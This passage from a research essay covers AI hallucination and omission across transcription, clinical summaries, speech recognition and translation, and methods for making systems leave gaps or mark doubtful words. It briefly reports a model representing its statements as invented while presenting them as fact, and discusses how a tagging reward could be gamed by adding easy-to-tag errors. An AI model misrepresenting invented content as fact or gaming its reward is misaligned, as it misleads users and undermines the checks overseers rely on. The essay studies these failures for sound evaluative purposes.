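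- Only the wrong answer has a hedge: 0.247 × 0.889 = 22%.
- Only the right answer has a hedge: 0.111 × 0.753 = 8%.
- Both or neither have a hedge: the remaining 70%.

Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues also counted emphatic words such as "definitely" and got 0.56. A reader who used the wording to pick the doubtful answer from such a pair would do only slightly better than chance.

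The models had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The service that ran them didn't provide the probabilities the models assigned to their words, so the study cannot show whether they had internal uncertainty that their answers left out.

### No signal, an unused signal or an unspoken one

A system that prints "Clark" from a blank form without comment could be doing so for three reasons. It may have no internal signal that the form is blank. It may have a signal that doesn't affect its answer. Or the signal may affect the answer, for example by shifting it to the most common surname, without producing a warning that the form is blank. The first problem needs better input or a better encoder, the second needs training that links the signal to abstention, and the third needs training to report the signal.

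The evidence points to different explanations in different cases. For blank images, the fine-tuning experiment by Ahmed and colleagues is strong evidence that the model has a signal it doesn't use, at least in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For missing passages of text, Nguyen and colleagues found a signal that affects the decision but is often outweighed. For obscure facts, Kazei's results suggest that Qwen3-1.7B has little signal to use. Claude Opus 5 sometimes internally represented its own statements as invented while presenting them as fact. This looks like a signal the model didn't report, though nobody has shown that it influenced what the model wrote.

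A probe alone cannot show whether a model registers that an input is missing or unreadable and uses that information. A probe can fail because the signal exists in a form it can't detect, and even when it finds a signal, the model may not use it, as in the letter-counting tests. Researchers also have to change the signal and check whether the answer changes. If removing the signal leaves the answer the same, the model wasn't using it. If the answer changes but the model never gave a warning, it was using the signal without reporting the problem.

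For damaged documents, researchers would start with readable pages and blur, stain or erase one word on each. They would train a probe on some kinds of damage and test it on others, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising a particular blur. They would also need pages with the same damage in the margin, where it hides nothing, to check that the probe detects an unreadable word and not just a dirty page. Finally, they would add or remove the signal as the model reached the damaged word, and record whether it printed the same word, a different one or a gap. The studies of missing images and unanswerable questions don't test whether a system registers that one word is unreadable when most of the page is readable.

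## What gets left out, and whose words are affected?

An omission is a gap in the output, unlike a missing attachment, which is a gap in the input. In the earlier example, the landlord's letter lists four tenants and the transcription lists three. All three names are correct, and nothing in the transcription suggests a fourth. A reader might become suspicious of an invented name, for example because it appears nowhere else, but can discover a missing one only by checking the letter.

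Checking a summary for omissions also takes more work than checking its claims. A reader can verify a claim by finding a passage in the source that supports it, but has to go through the whole source to confirm that nothing important is missing, and the summary was supposed to save them that work.

The two kinds of error need separate measures:

fabrication rate = unsupported statements in the output / all statements in the output

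omission rate = relevant statements missing from the output / all relevant statements in the source

A developer can reduce fabrication just by making a system write less, but this can increase omissions. Any word missing from a transcription is an omission, but a summary has to leave out most of its source, so someone must decide what it should include before its omissions can be identified.

### Asking models what is missing

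*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find omissions when given the source. Each of 14 models received an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list exactly what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A simple program can solve the task by comparing the two versions.

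The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the listed lines that really were missing) with recall (the share of the missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 10 lines of a 100-line poem are missing. A model that lists 10 lines and gets 7 right has a precision, recall and F1 of 70%. A model that copies out the whole poem has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, so its F1 is 18%. The last column of the table gives the average when the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line".

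| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash, reasoning mode | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 | – |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 52.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 | – |

On poems, Mixtral did worse than it would have by copying out everything, although it scored perfectly on a common test of finding one planted fact in a text of the same length.

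Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a Harry Potter line stands out in an old poem even to a reader who has never seen the original. Inserting lines by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

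Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism that current language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. For each token it processes, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, q, and compares it with another list, called a key, for each token it can draw on. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share of attention that token j receives is:

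attention to token j = e^(q · kⱼ) / (e^(q · k₁) + e^(q · k₂) + … + e^(q · kₙ))

A deleted line, unlike an added one, has no keys that a query can match. Attention shares always add up to 100%, so the attention goes to other text instead.

Marking the gaps raised the three models' averages by 16 to 22 points, which fits this explanation. But the markers also showed the models where to look, which would help a person too. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 52% with every gap marked, so having nothing to attend to cannot be its only problem.

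The models also did worse when less was missing, especially on poems and numbers. The researchers suggest that a long gap lets a model copy steadily from the original, while scattered single-line gaps keep interrupting the copying. If so, a single missing tenant is harder for a model to find than a missing page. Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% on average and used about 8,000 extra tokens, more than the average length of the two texts combined.

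Newer scores are scarce. In the ranking on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, versions of Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 hold the top four places. *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page on Wizwand, which collects benchmark results, lists May 2026 scores for a pipeline that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an even older model. The pipeline scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on code changes. Its label, "PDF→code", suggests that a program did some of the work, which would explain the near-perfect scores on poems and numbers. A program that compares lines would be much less useful for checking a summary, because a summary rewords whatever it keeps.

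Language models that developers use to grade other models' output also have trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines AI judges of clinical notes. A panel checked the errors that the judges proposed and confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses, 24.6% of the fabrications and only 6.1% of the omissions. A judge has no text to quote as evidence of an omission, as it does for a fabrication. Markers cannot help here, because anyone who knows where to put them has already found the omission. An automated search for better instructions produced a different solution, in which the judge lists individual items and checks for each one.

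### Summaries of medical records

Some of the most detailed counts of omissions come from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. The study tested 18 variations in the model's instructions and workflow. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

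| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to harm patients. That is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of major errors. A hospital that checked only for unsupported statements would therefore miss most of the major errors. Of the hallucinations, 56 were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation and so were misreadings rather than fabrications.

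Instructions made a large difference. In one series of experiments, changes such as stricter headings and a list of writing rules cut major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes. But when the model had to extract a list of facts before writing the note, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25, compared with an earlier set of instructions.

Fabrication may be falling faster than omission. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, report that 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations and 47% omitted relevant information. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists results from a later pilot at Stanford, in which 2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of hospital stays contained hallucinations and 25% had omissions. The tasks and reviewers differed,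 so the comparison is rough.

The reward-based view would predict this pattern if the people and models that grade answers notice fabrications more often than omissions. Training would then penalise fabrication more heavily, and a model that left out a doubtful detail would often go unpenalised. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would help the reward-based view account for omission, which that view otherwise explains poorly.

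Some omissions occur because the model did not have the information. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the items missing from the Stanford summaries often concerned events after the software had produced its overnight draft, or laboratory results stored outside the notes. In other cases the model had the information but did not treat it as important. The summaries could also add to what a doctor knew. Stanford (2026) describes one that drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which the doctor had not been fully aware of.

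Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, found both causes of omission in a tool built into records software from the American company Epic. Ten doctors who commented on 147 summaries reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations 5 times. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the model had received. Another 27 comments concerned the tool's limit of 8,192 tokens, which in one case left room for only two notes. A doctor who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the model dropped a fact or never received it.

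Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a newer Epic tool across seven hospitals in a preprint from August 2026. The tool's 706 summaries drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a post on a company blog. Hospital notes repeat one another and many concern old problems, so the summaries did not necessarily miss 94% of the relevant information. Measuring how much they lost would require reading the unused notes.

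Yesil Science also reports that an automated detector flagged 11.79% of the facts in the summaries as hallucinated, but the researchers had validated the detector against doctors' judgments on only five summaries. When the tool summarised the same case twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time. Comparing repeated summaries could therefore reveal some omissions without anyone reading the full record, though not those that both versions share.

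Human review catches some errors much better than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department where doctors removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions from AI drafts but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. The trial's assessors judged none of the errors left in the final records to be seriously consequential. Omissions may be even harder to catch, because a wrong expansion is at least visible in the draft.

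Doctors leave things out too, so the alternative to an incomplete AI summary is often an incomplete human one. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in each note written by a person. In their own study, the set of AI notes with the fewest omissions had about two per note, all minor, although different reviewers counted them. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had not left out important information.

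AI systems leave out some kinds of information more than others. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* covers tools that turn a consultation into a draft note. The tools most often left out the patient's social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms the patient had described. Much of this comes from the patient, so a note can keep the doctor's diagnosis but lose the patient's account of the problem. When a normal finding is missing, the next doctor can't tell whether the test was normal or nobody did it.

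### Silence and pauses in recorded speech

Speech recognition systems, which turn recordings into text, can invent words when nobody is speaking. The best-known evidence concerns OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, which includes recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people.

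Hallucinations were more common in recordings with long pauses or weak vocal activity, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). People with aphasia often pause for longer while they search for a word, so they are more exposed to this error. Unlike errors on a rare script, it can occur even when the speaker uses English words that are very common in the training data, because the silences between them give the system little information.

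Later researchers isolated the problem by using recordings without speech, where the correct transcript is empty. The usual word error rate can't be calculated for these recordings because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. A benchmark of only speech would also miss the problem.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examined how the type and length of a sound affect what Whisper writes. The large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of the inputs, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports. Typical outputs were repeated acknowledgements, phrases from subtitles and markers for applause. This fits the view that systems fall back on their training, since subtitles often contain such text when nobody is talking.

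The rate depends heavily on the test. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same version of Whisper on a different set of recordings. They also found that a simple classifier could predict these hallucinations from information in the audio encoder. They cut the rate to 27.3% by altering the encoder's internal numbers, though this slightly reduced accuracy on speech. So at least part of the problem is that Whisper's encoder contains a useful signal that the model does not use.

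Other systems make the same error. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of recordings that contained only noise, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio did so for 35.5%. The paper's own system, trained to recognise when the audio is uncertain, did so for 4.5%. Its developers chose the recordings themselves, but the result suggests that training can greatly reduce the problem.

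Some newer systems learn from transcripts that Whisper produced, so they could also learn its errors. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* raises this concern about Distil-Whisper, a smaller system trained in this way. But Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), so a system does not always inherit this fault in full.

These rates are far above the 1% in *Careless Whisper* because the recordings contain no speech, so they do not show that systems have become worse. They also do not show whether people with aphasia still get worse transcripts than other speakers. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the original comparison with current systems and count both dropped and invented words.

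### Dialects, local shorthand and translation

Pronunciation can make speech unfamiliar even when the language is common. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A gap remained when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar could not explain it. The researchers suggested that the training data had too few recordings of Black speakers. All five systems are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

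Written language has local conventions too. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluates an AI adviser in African primary care. Of the adviser's 1,469 responses, 50 contained fabricated or clinically inaccurate information. In 14 of these, the adviser misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. It read "FGC", the clinic's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

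These notes were in English and the numbers were legible, but the system interpreted them by conventions that did not apply in the clinic. More English text from elsewhere might even strengthen the wrong reading, whereas a short list of local abbreviations could correct it.

Hallucinations in translation are more clearly linked to the amount of training data. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues studied more than 100 language pairs and found that hallucinations occurred mainly in pairs with little training data and in translations out of English. A translation can be fluent but have little to do with the original, and the person who needs it usually can't check because they can't read both languages.

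One such error contributed to the loss of an asylum case, the news site Rest of World reported in 2023. A Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan applied for asylum in the United States. She said in interviews that she had gone through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to say that others were with her, and a judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who later checked the documents, found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

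On an ordinary accuracy test, this misreading would count as a few wrong pronouns in a long document, but in the asylum case it made a consistent account look inconsistent. The judge had no reason to blame the translation, because the English sentence was grammatical and plausible.

### Who bears the errors

For rare scripts and translation, there is good evidence that errors fall hardest on people poorly represented in the training data. For speech, the evidence on dialect is older, and the problem with pauses has a partly different cause. The pattern has exceptions because a model may abstain when the material is unfamiliar, as Claude Mythos Preview often did on questions from Wikipedia articles in 12 languages.

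Error rates also understate the inequality if some people are less able to get errors corrected. Suppose a system makes errors in 2% of one group's sentences and readers catch 80% of them, so 0.4% of sentences stay wrong. If it makes errors in 4% of another group's sentences and readers catch only 10% of them, 3.6% stay wrong. The second group's error rate is twice the first's before correction and nine times the first's after it. An English speaker can often spot a bad transcript of their own words, while the woman in the asylum case depended on someone else to read the English statement.

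People often reply that many of these people had no transcription or translation before, so the fair comparison is with having neither. This is often right. In the African study, 83% of the adviser's responses fully addressed the clinical problem and another 14% mostly did. A transcript with a third of its words wrong can still help a historian find the right recording in an uncatalogued archive. A rough translation can help a traveller find a clinic, and the traveller can ask again if the directions make no sense.

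The reply is much weaker when software replaces an available human interpreter, and it fails when an official treats the output as the person's own words. Without a translation, the judge in the asylum case would have known that something was missing and would have needed to find an interpreter. The faulty translation hid that need and gave the judge a reason to disbelieve the asylum seeker.

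## Can a system be made to leave a gap instead of guessing?

If the translation tool had marked the doubtful pronouns in the Afghan woman's statement, the judge would have had a reason to call an interpreter. But somebody has to fill each gap, and some gaps replace readings that would have been right. Whether a gap is better than a guess therefore depends on how much harm and extra work each would cause.

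### Errors against gaps

Suppose an office has 1,000 damaged form fields. A system is 95% sure of its reading of each of 700 fields, 60% sure for another 200 and 20% sure for the last 100. It is well calibrated, so these are the shares it gets right. If it fills in everything, it makes 35 errors in the first group, 80 in the second and 80 in the third, or 195 in total. If it answers only when it is more than 90% sure, it makes 35 errors and leaves 300 gaps. The stricter rule avoids 160 errors but withholds 140 correct readings.

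Let a gap cost 1 unit, such as the price of having a clerk look at the original, and let an error cost k units:

total cost = k × errors + gaps

| Rule | Errors | Gaps | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 2 | Cost if k = 10 | Cost if k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in everything | 195 | 0 | **195** | 390 | 1,950 | 5,850 |
| Answer above 50% | 115 | 100 | 215 | **330** | 1,250 | 3,550 |
| Answer above 90% | 35 | 300 | 335 | 370 | **650** | 1,350 |
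| Leave everything blank | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |

Each rule has the lowest total penalty at some value of k, where an error is k times as bad as a gap. If a gap has a penalty of 1, an answer given with confidence c has an expected penalty of k × (1 − c), so it is worth giving only if c is above 1 − 1/k. When an error is ten times as bad as a gap, the threshold is 90%. Kalai and colleagues' confidence target expresses the same trade-off. A low threshold might be justified for a mailing list, and a very high one for a prescription.

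This assumes that the confidence figures are accurate. Suppose the system instead reports 99%, 95% and 92% for the three groups. Every field then clears the 90% threshold, so the office gets 195 errors and no gaps. Clerks can fix this by checking a sample at each confidence level and raising the threshold to 97%. If the system reports 95% for both the 700 best fields and the 100 worst, however, a 90% threshold gives 115 errors and 200 gaps. Checking a sample would show that fields marked 95% are right only about 86% of the time, but no threshold could separate the two groups.

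*Know What You do Not Know* tested three vision-language models on corrupted images and found that they estimated their own uncertainty less well as the corruption became more severe.

The second kind of failure also occurs in recent models. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked models 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. One option was always that the image did not show enough detail to tell. They judged that a detail had probably been lost when a model got a question wrong from the whole photograph but right when it also received the photograph cut into pieces. Two Claude models and two Gemini models said they couldn't tell in about half of these cases. The Claude models gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 70 or more in only 5% to 9% of these cases, compared with 43% to 48% for the Gemini models. All of Gemini's wrong guesses had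 a confidence of at least 70, so discarding answers below 70 would have caught none of them.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores well, worsens a language model's calibration, while the paper's own version, which also rewards calibration, improves it.

### Asking for gaps

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to mark text it can't read. The prompt from Gardella and colleagues told models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" (Spanish for "illegible") where text was unreadable, but this failed with most models on the unreadable patch of Uruguayan microfilm. Some systems never received the instruction because they used a fixed OCR prompt of their own. Gardella and colleagues also didn't count how often models used the marker on other pages, so their study shows that the instruction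 is unreliable but not how much it helps.

Telling a model that a question may have no answer can help it recognize when there isn't one. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (2025) altered questions about multi-page documents so that the documents no longer contained the answers. Models were better at detecting these questions when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, or when it included text extracted from the document by OCR.

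Models may do better still when they have to report on legibility separately. Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes on plain grey backgrounds and asked seven models from 2026 to give each code, state whether they could read it, and rate their confidence. No model got any code right when the text was less than half the size it could usually read. But no model claimed to have read more than 14% of these codes, and some never claimed to.

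This is much better than the microfilm result, but the task was also easier to decline because a random code, unlike a half-legible letter, gives a model no context to guess from. Vohra and Xu similarly suggest that Gemini made confident errors on photographs because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible answer. Their results therefore don't show that a separate question about legibility would have stopped models from inventing words in the Uruguayan archive.

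### Training a model to mark doubtful words

Developers can also train a model to keep its guess but mark it as doubtful. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, trained a model to put tags around the parts of a transcription that it predicts are unreliable. The research-summary website Paper Notes describes the method in a post of the same title.

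Training had two stages. The researchers ran an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on degraded pages, compared its transcriptions with the correct text, and put tags around its mistakes. They then fine-tuned the model on these tagged transcriptions, so the tags matched its own weaknesses. "I don't know" examples worked for the same reason in the fine-tuning experiments on unfamiliar questions. Without this fine-tuning on tagged transcriptions, the model almost never learned to use tags.

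The second stage was reinforcement learning on 107,520 images. The model wrote several transcriptions of each image, and training favoured those with the highest reward:

reward = (1 − e) + 0.9 × η × e × F

Here e is the error rate, and F measures how well the tags match the errors, from 0 to 1. F penalizes unnecessary tags more than missed errors. η is normally 1, but drops to 0.5 if the transcription's length is badly wrong. With no tags, a page with an error rate of 16% gets 0.84. Tags with an F of 0.7 add 0.9 × 0.16 × 0.7, for a total of 0.94.

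Because of the 0.9, even a perfectly tagged page can earn at most 1 − 0.1e, so errors always lower the maximum score. Without it, a model could earn full marks for a page of nonsense by tagging all of it. When the researchers replaced 0.9 with 1, the model moved in that direction. Its tags matched its errors better, but its accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.767.

This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. A page with 20% errors and a tag score of 0.9 earns 0.96, more than the 0.94 in the example above, so a model could still gain by adding errors that are easy to tag. The model tested doesn't seem to have done so. Its accuracy was almost the same as the 0.840 of a Qwen model that flagged words by a standard measure of uncertainty in the same tests.

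The η term guards against omission. The scoring counts missing text next to a tag as flagged, so a model could drop a difficult passage and leave a tag in its place. Without this term, the model shortened its output and its accuracy fell to 0.782.

On 2,048 test pages, the tags had an F1 of 0.685. F1 combines precision, here the share of tagged words that were wrong, and recall, the share of wrong words that were tagged. The best of three general models, Claude Opus 4, scored 0.205, though all three are now old. A method that compared the outputs of five models scored 0.491.

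Recall was 0.620, which implies a precision of about 0.77. On a page of 1,000 words with 161 errors, the model would therefore tag about 131 words, of which 100 would be wrong and 31 right. It would miss the other 61 errors. About 7% of the untagged words would still be wrong, compared with 16% of all words. The test pages were book texts with artificial blur, noise and stains, and real archives may be harder.

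The training rewards tags on wrong words, so a model that correctly guesses a blurred word from context should leave it untagged. An untagged word may therefore have been illegible. That suits someone who wants the right surname, but an archivist who needs to know which letters survive on the page would need a different rule.

### Identity cards, invoices and prescriptions

A model can mark damage more finely, character by character. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 questions about damaged identity cards, invoices, prescriptions and similar documents. The researchers, mostly at ByteDance, blurred or covered characters in the answers and labelled each character as clear, partly hidden but recognisable, or unrecognisable. A model should copy the clear characters, copy and mark the recognisable ones, and leave a space for the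 rest. On one food label, an ordinary model read the carbohydrate content as 54.1g, while the model the researchers trained reported the second digit as hidden.

They trained this model, which has seven billion parameters, on worked examples and then with a reward that covered its handling of clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer. It averaged 58.05 on the benchmark, compared with 30.21 for GPT-4o and 35.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models. Its scores on three standard OCR tests stayed within two points of its base model's. When the reward covered only clear characters, its score on unclear ones fell from 61.3 to 44.2, so training improved the handling of unclear characters mainly when the reward included them.

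The lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o is on a score of how closely strings of characters match, so it does not mean that the model hallucinated 28% less often. GPT-4o also scored lower on clear characters (22.8) than on unclear ones (36.1), although it reads clear text well. This suggests that some of its deficit came from the unusual output format, which the smaller model had been trained to produce. The lead was also larger on the test's receipts (31 points), which came from a collection that also supplied training data, than on synthetic cards (14.5 points).

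Newer general models differ greatly in how they handle unreadable text. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* asked eight models about chart labels that the researchers had blurred and that could not be worked out from the rest of the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 8%, and each of the other six in 19% or less. GPT-5.2 invented content in 96% of cases, sometimes while expressing doubt. For a blurred label that read "Academic Funding", it answered "Customer Support", a category found nowhere in the chart.

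GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable label more often when it described a whole chart, doing so 23% of the time. The paper suggests that direct questions push models towards definite answers because training rewards models for being helpful. A form-reading program that asks a model for each field in turn could have the same effect.

### Checking what the model received

Software around a model can catch some problems, such as a missing file, before the model answers. Vohra and Xu worked out how seven models' services handle images and could predict how many tokens each image would use. Their predictions matched the services' counts for every printed-code image the services accepted. An ordinary program could therefore use these counts to confirm that an image had arrived and tell the user. It would have to rely on the count rather than on what the user meant to attach, because Asadi and colleagues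 found that a false line about an attachment made chat apps describe images that weren't there.

The same rules can be used to calculate how much detail an image loses before the model receives it. In a photograph of 8000 by 6000 pixels, a car 20 pixels wide is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photograph and returns an error, so the sender at least knows that the model has not seen it.

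Predicting which questions the lost detail will affect is harder. Vohra and Xu built a check that calculated whether a detail 16 pixels high would stay readable, and cut the photograph into pieces only if the detail would not. For Claude and Gemini, the check left at least 96% of photographs whole, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than when the researchers cut up every photograph. A detail can be large enough for a model to read as a letter but still too small for it to answer a question about an object.

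Detecting unfamiliar content is a separate problem. Kang, Setlur and colleagues could measure how unfamiliar an image was by comparing it with the training data, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. The company could ask the model to point out anything unusual, but the answer may be unreliable. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer and larger models cope better with anomalous and ambiguous images than earlier ones, but still tend to follow instructions so strictly that they hallucinate.

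### Reading the same text again

Another check is to have the model read the same text several times. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a model five versions of each word image: the original and four slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled copies. The check discards any reading too long to fit in the image. It then outputs the most common reading if at least half of the remaining readings match it and the others are not too different. Otherwise, it leaves a gap.

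For the small model LLaVA-Phi3 on 3,000 images of words, the reported rates work out as follows. A runaway reading has at least twice as many character errors as the text has characters.

| | Release every reading | Release only agreed readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,101 | 2,059 |
| Wrong | 899 | 626 |
| Withheld | 0 | 315 |
| Runaway readings released | 101 | 1 |

The check removed nearly all the runaway readings and withheld only 42 correct ones. But it caught just 273 of the 899 wrong readings, because a model can make the same mistake on all five versions. By the formula above, the check is worth using when an error does more than about 1.15 times as much harm as a gap. This doesn't count the extra computing time, which is about 4.5 times as long with the check. Withholding a similar share of readings based on the model's own confidence left about 20 runaway readings per thousand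 released, compared with 0.3 for the check.

Comparing different systems can catch errors that one system repeats. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) relies on the fact that models tend to agree when they read a text correctly and differ when they misread it. In the Uruguayan archive, models wrote different words for the same unreadable patch, so comparing their output would have exposed the invention. Comparison would not help with the blurred forms in the surname example if every system had learned that Clark is more common than Clerk, because they would all print "Clark".

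A conventional OCR system makes a better second reader for this purpose because it depends less on context, as Lee and colleagues found with altered words. Gardella and colleagues also saw signs that the two types of system fail in different places, and suggest combining them. However, comparing their readings would produce many false alarms. DocTR got about 25% of words wrong on a typical Uruguayan page, so it would disagree with a better system on roughly a quarter of the words. An archive could reduce the false alarms by comparing only names, dates and numbers.

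### Removing the input

Another approach is to cover the field and run the system again. If the answer stays the same, the field may have contributed nothing. In *CiteVQA*, the newsletter author vladbogo describes how the designers of a document benchmark used a version of this test. They hid one piece of evidence at a time and marked it as crucial if a strong model could no longer answer correctly. They also found that models often gave the right answer but cited the wrong place in the document.

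Comparing probabilities, as Karamolegkou and colleagues did, works better than comparing only the words. In the surname example, comparing words would reject every correctly read Clark, because the system also prints that name when the field is covered. The clean image makes Clark more likely than the covered field does, so the system can print the name, but it should leave a gap for the blurred image, which makes Clark less likely. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

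Developers who can see inside a model can also use probes on its internal numbers to decide when it should abstain from reading text, as *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) does.

A second language model can also filter the output. In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (2026), such a filter reduced users' exposure to hallucinated document content by 36% on average and up to 88%. Hallucination rates were higher for numbers than for words, and numbers are also harder to judge from context.

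### The objection that people punish gaps

Developers may not want a system to leave gaps, even if it can. People may prefer a product that always answers, and a system that leaves too many gaps is less useful. None of these studies measured whether customers abandon products that leave gaps, but several show how a gap can count against a system.

Vohra and Xu's own accuracy scores count a lucky guess as right, but count "cannot tell" and a rejected photograph as wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 50.7% at its default setting because the service rejected the photographs for 215 of the 601 questions. It scored 79.0% on the others. When the researchers cut up the photographs, its overall score rose to 83.7%. More than half of the gaps were therefore unnecessary, since the model must have answered at least 117 of the 215 rejected questions correctly even if it got all the others right.

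Models that abstain can also leave out answers they could have given. This happened in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, and when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with a penalty.

But a model that reports what it can't read doesn't always rank lower. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were almost equal at describing charts (90.2 and 91.6 out of 100), and Gemini was slightly better at reasoning about them (81.0% and 78.4%). Gemini was also right more often when it filled in labels that could be inferred from the rest of the chart, although these figures don't show how often it didn't fill them in.

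Software can also use a "cannot tell" reply to get a better answer before anything reaches the customer. Vohra and Xu tested a rule that sends the whole photograph first and adds enlarged pieces only if the model replies that it can't tell or gives a confidence below 70. Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.9%, close to the 83.5% reached when every photograph was cut up, and the rule used at most 70% as many image tokens. It worked less well for Gemini, which more often replied confidently when it had lost details.

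This works only when a closer look is possible. If the only copy is a poor microfilm, a person has to examine the gap or accept it. If each of the Berrutti Archive's three million pages had one damaged field, and the system left 30% of those fields blank, people would have 900,000 gaps to examine. At a minute each, that is 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. An archive without those staff might do better with marked guesses. A family searching for Medina could find "Medina", tagged as doubtful, and check the film, but their search would miss the record if the field read "[ilegible]".

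## Should people presume that the output is reliable?

AI systems rarely mark the passages they could not read, so people who receive a clean transcription have to decide for themselves whether to trust it. Many presume that it is right, as they would presume that a photocopy matches the original, although even photocopies can contain errors.

### Scanners that changed numbers

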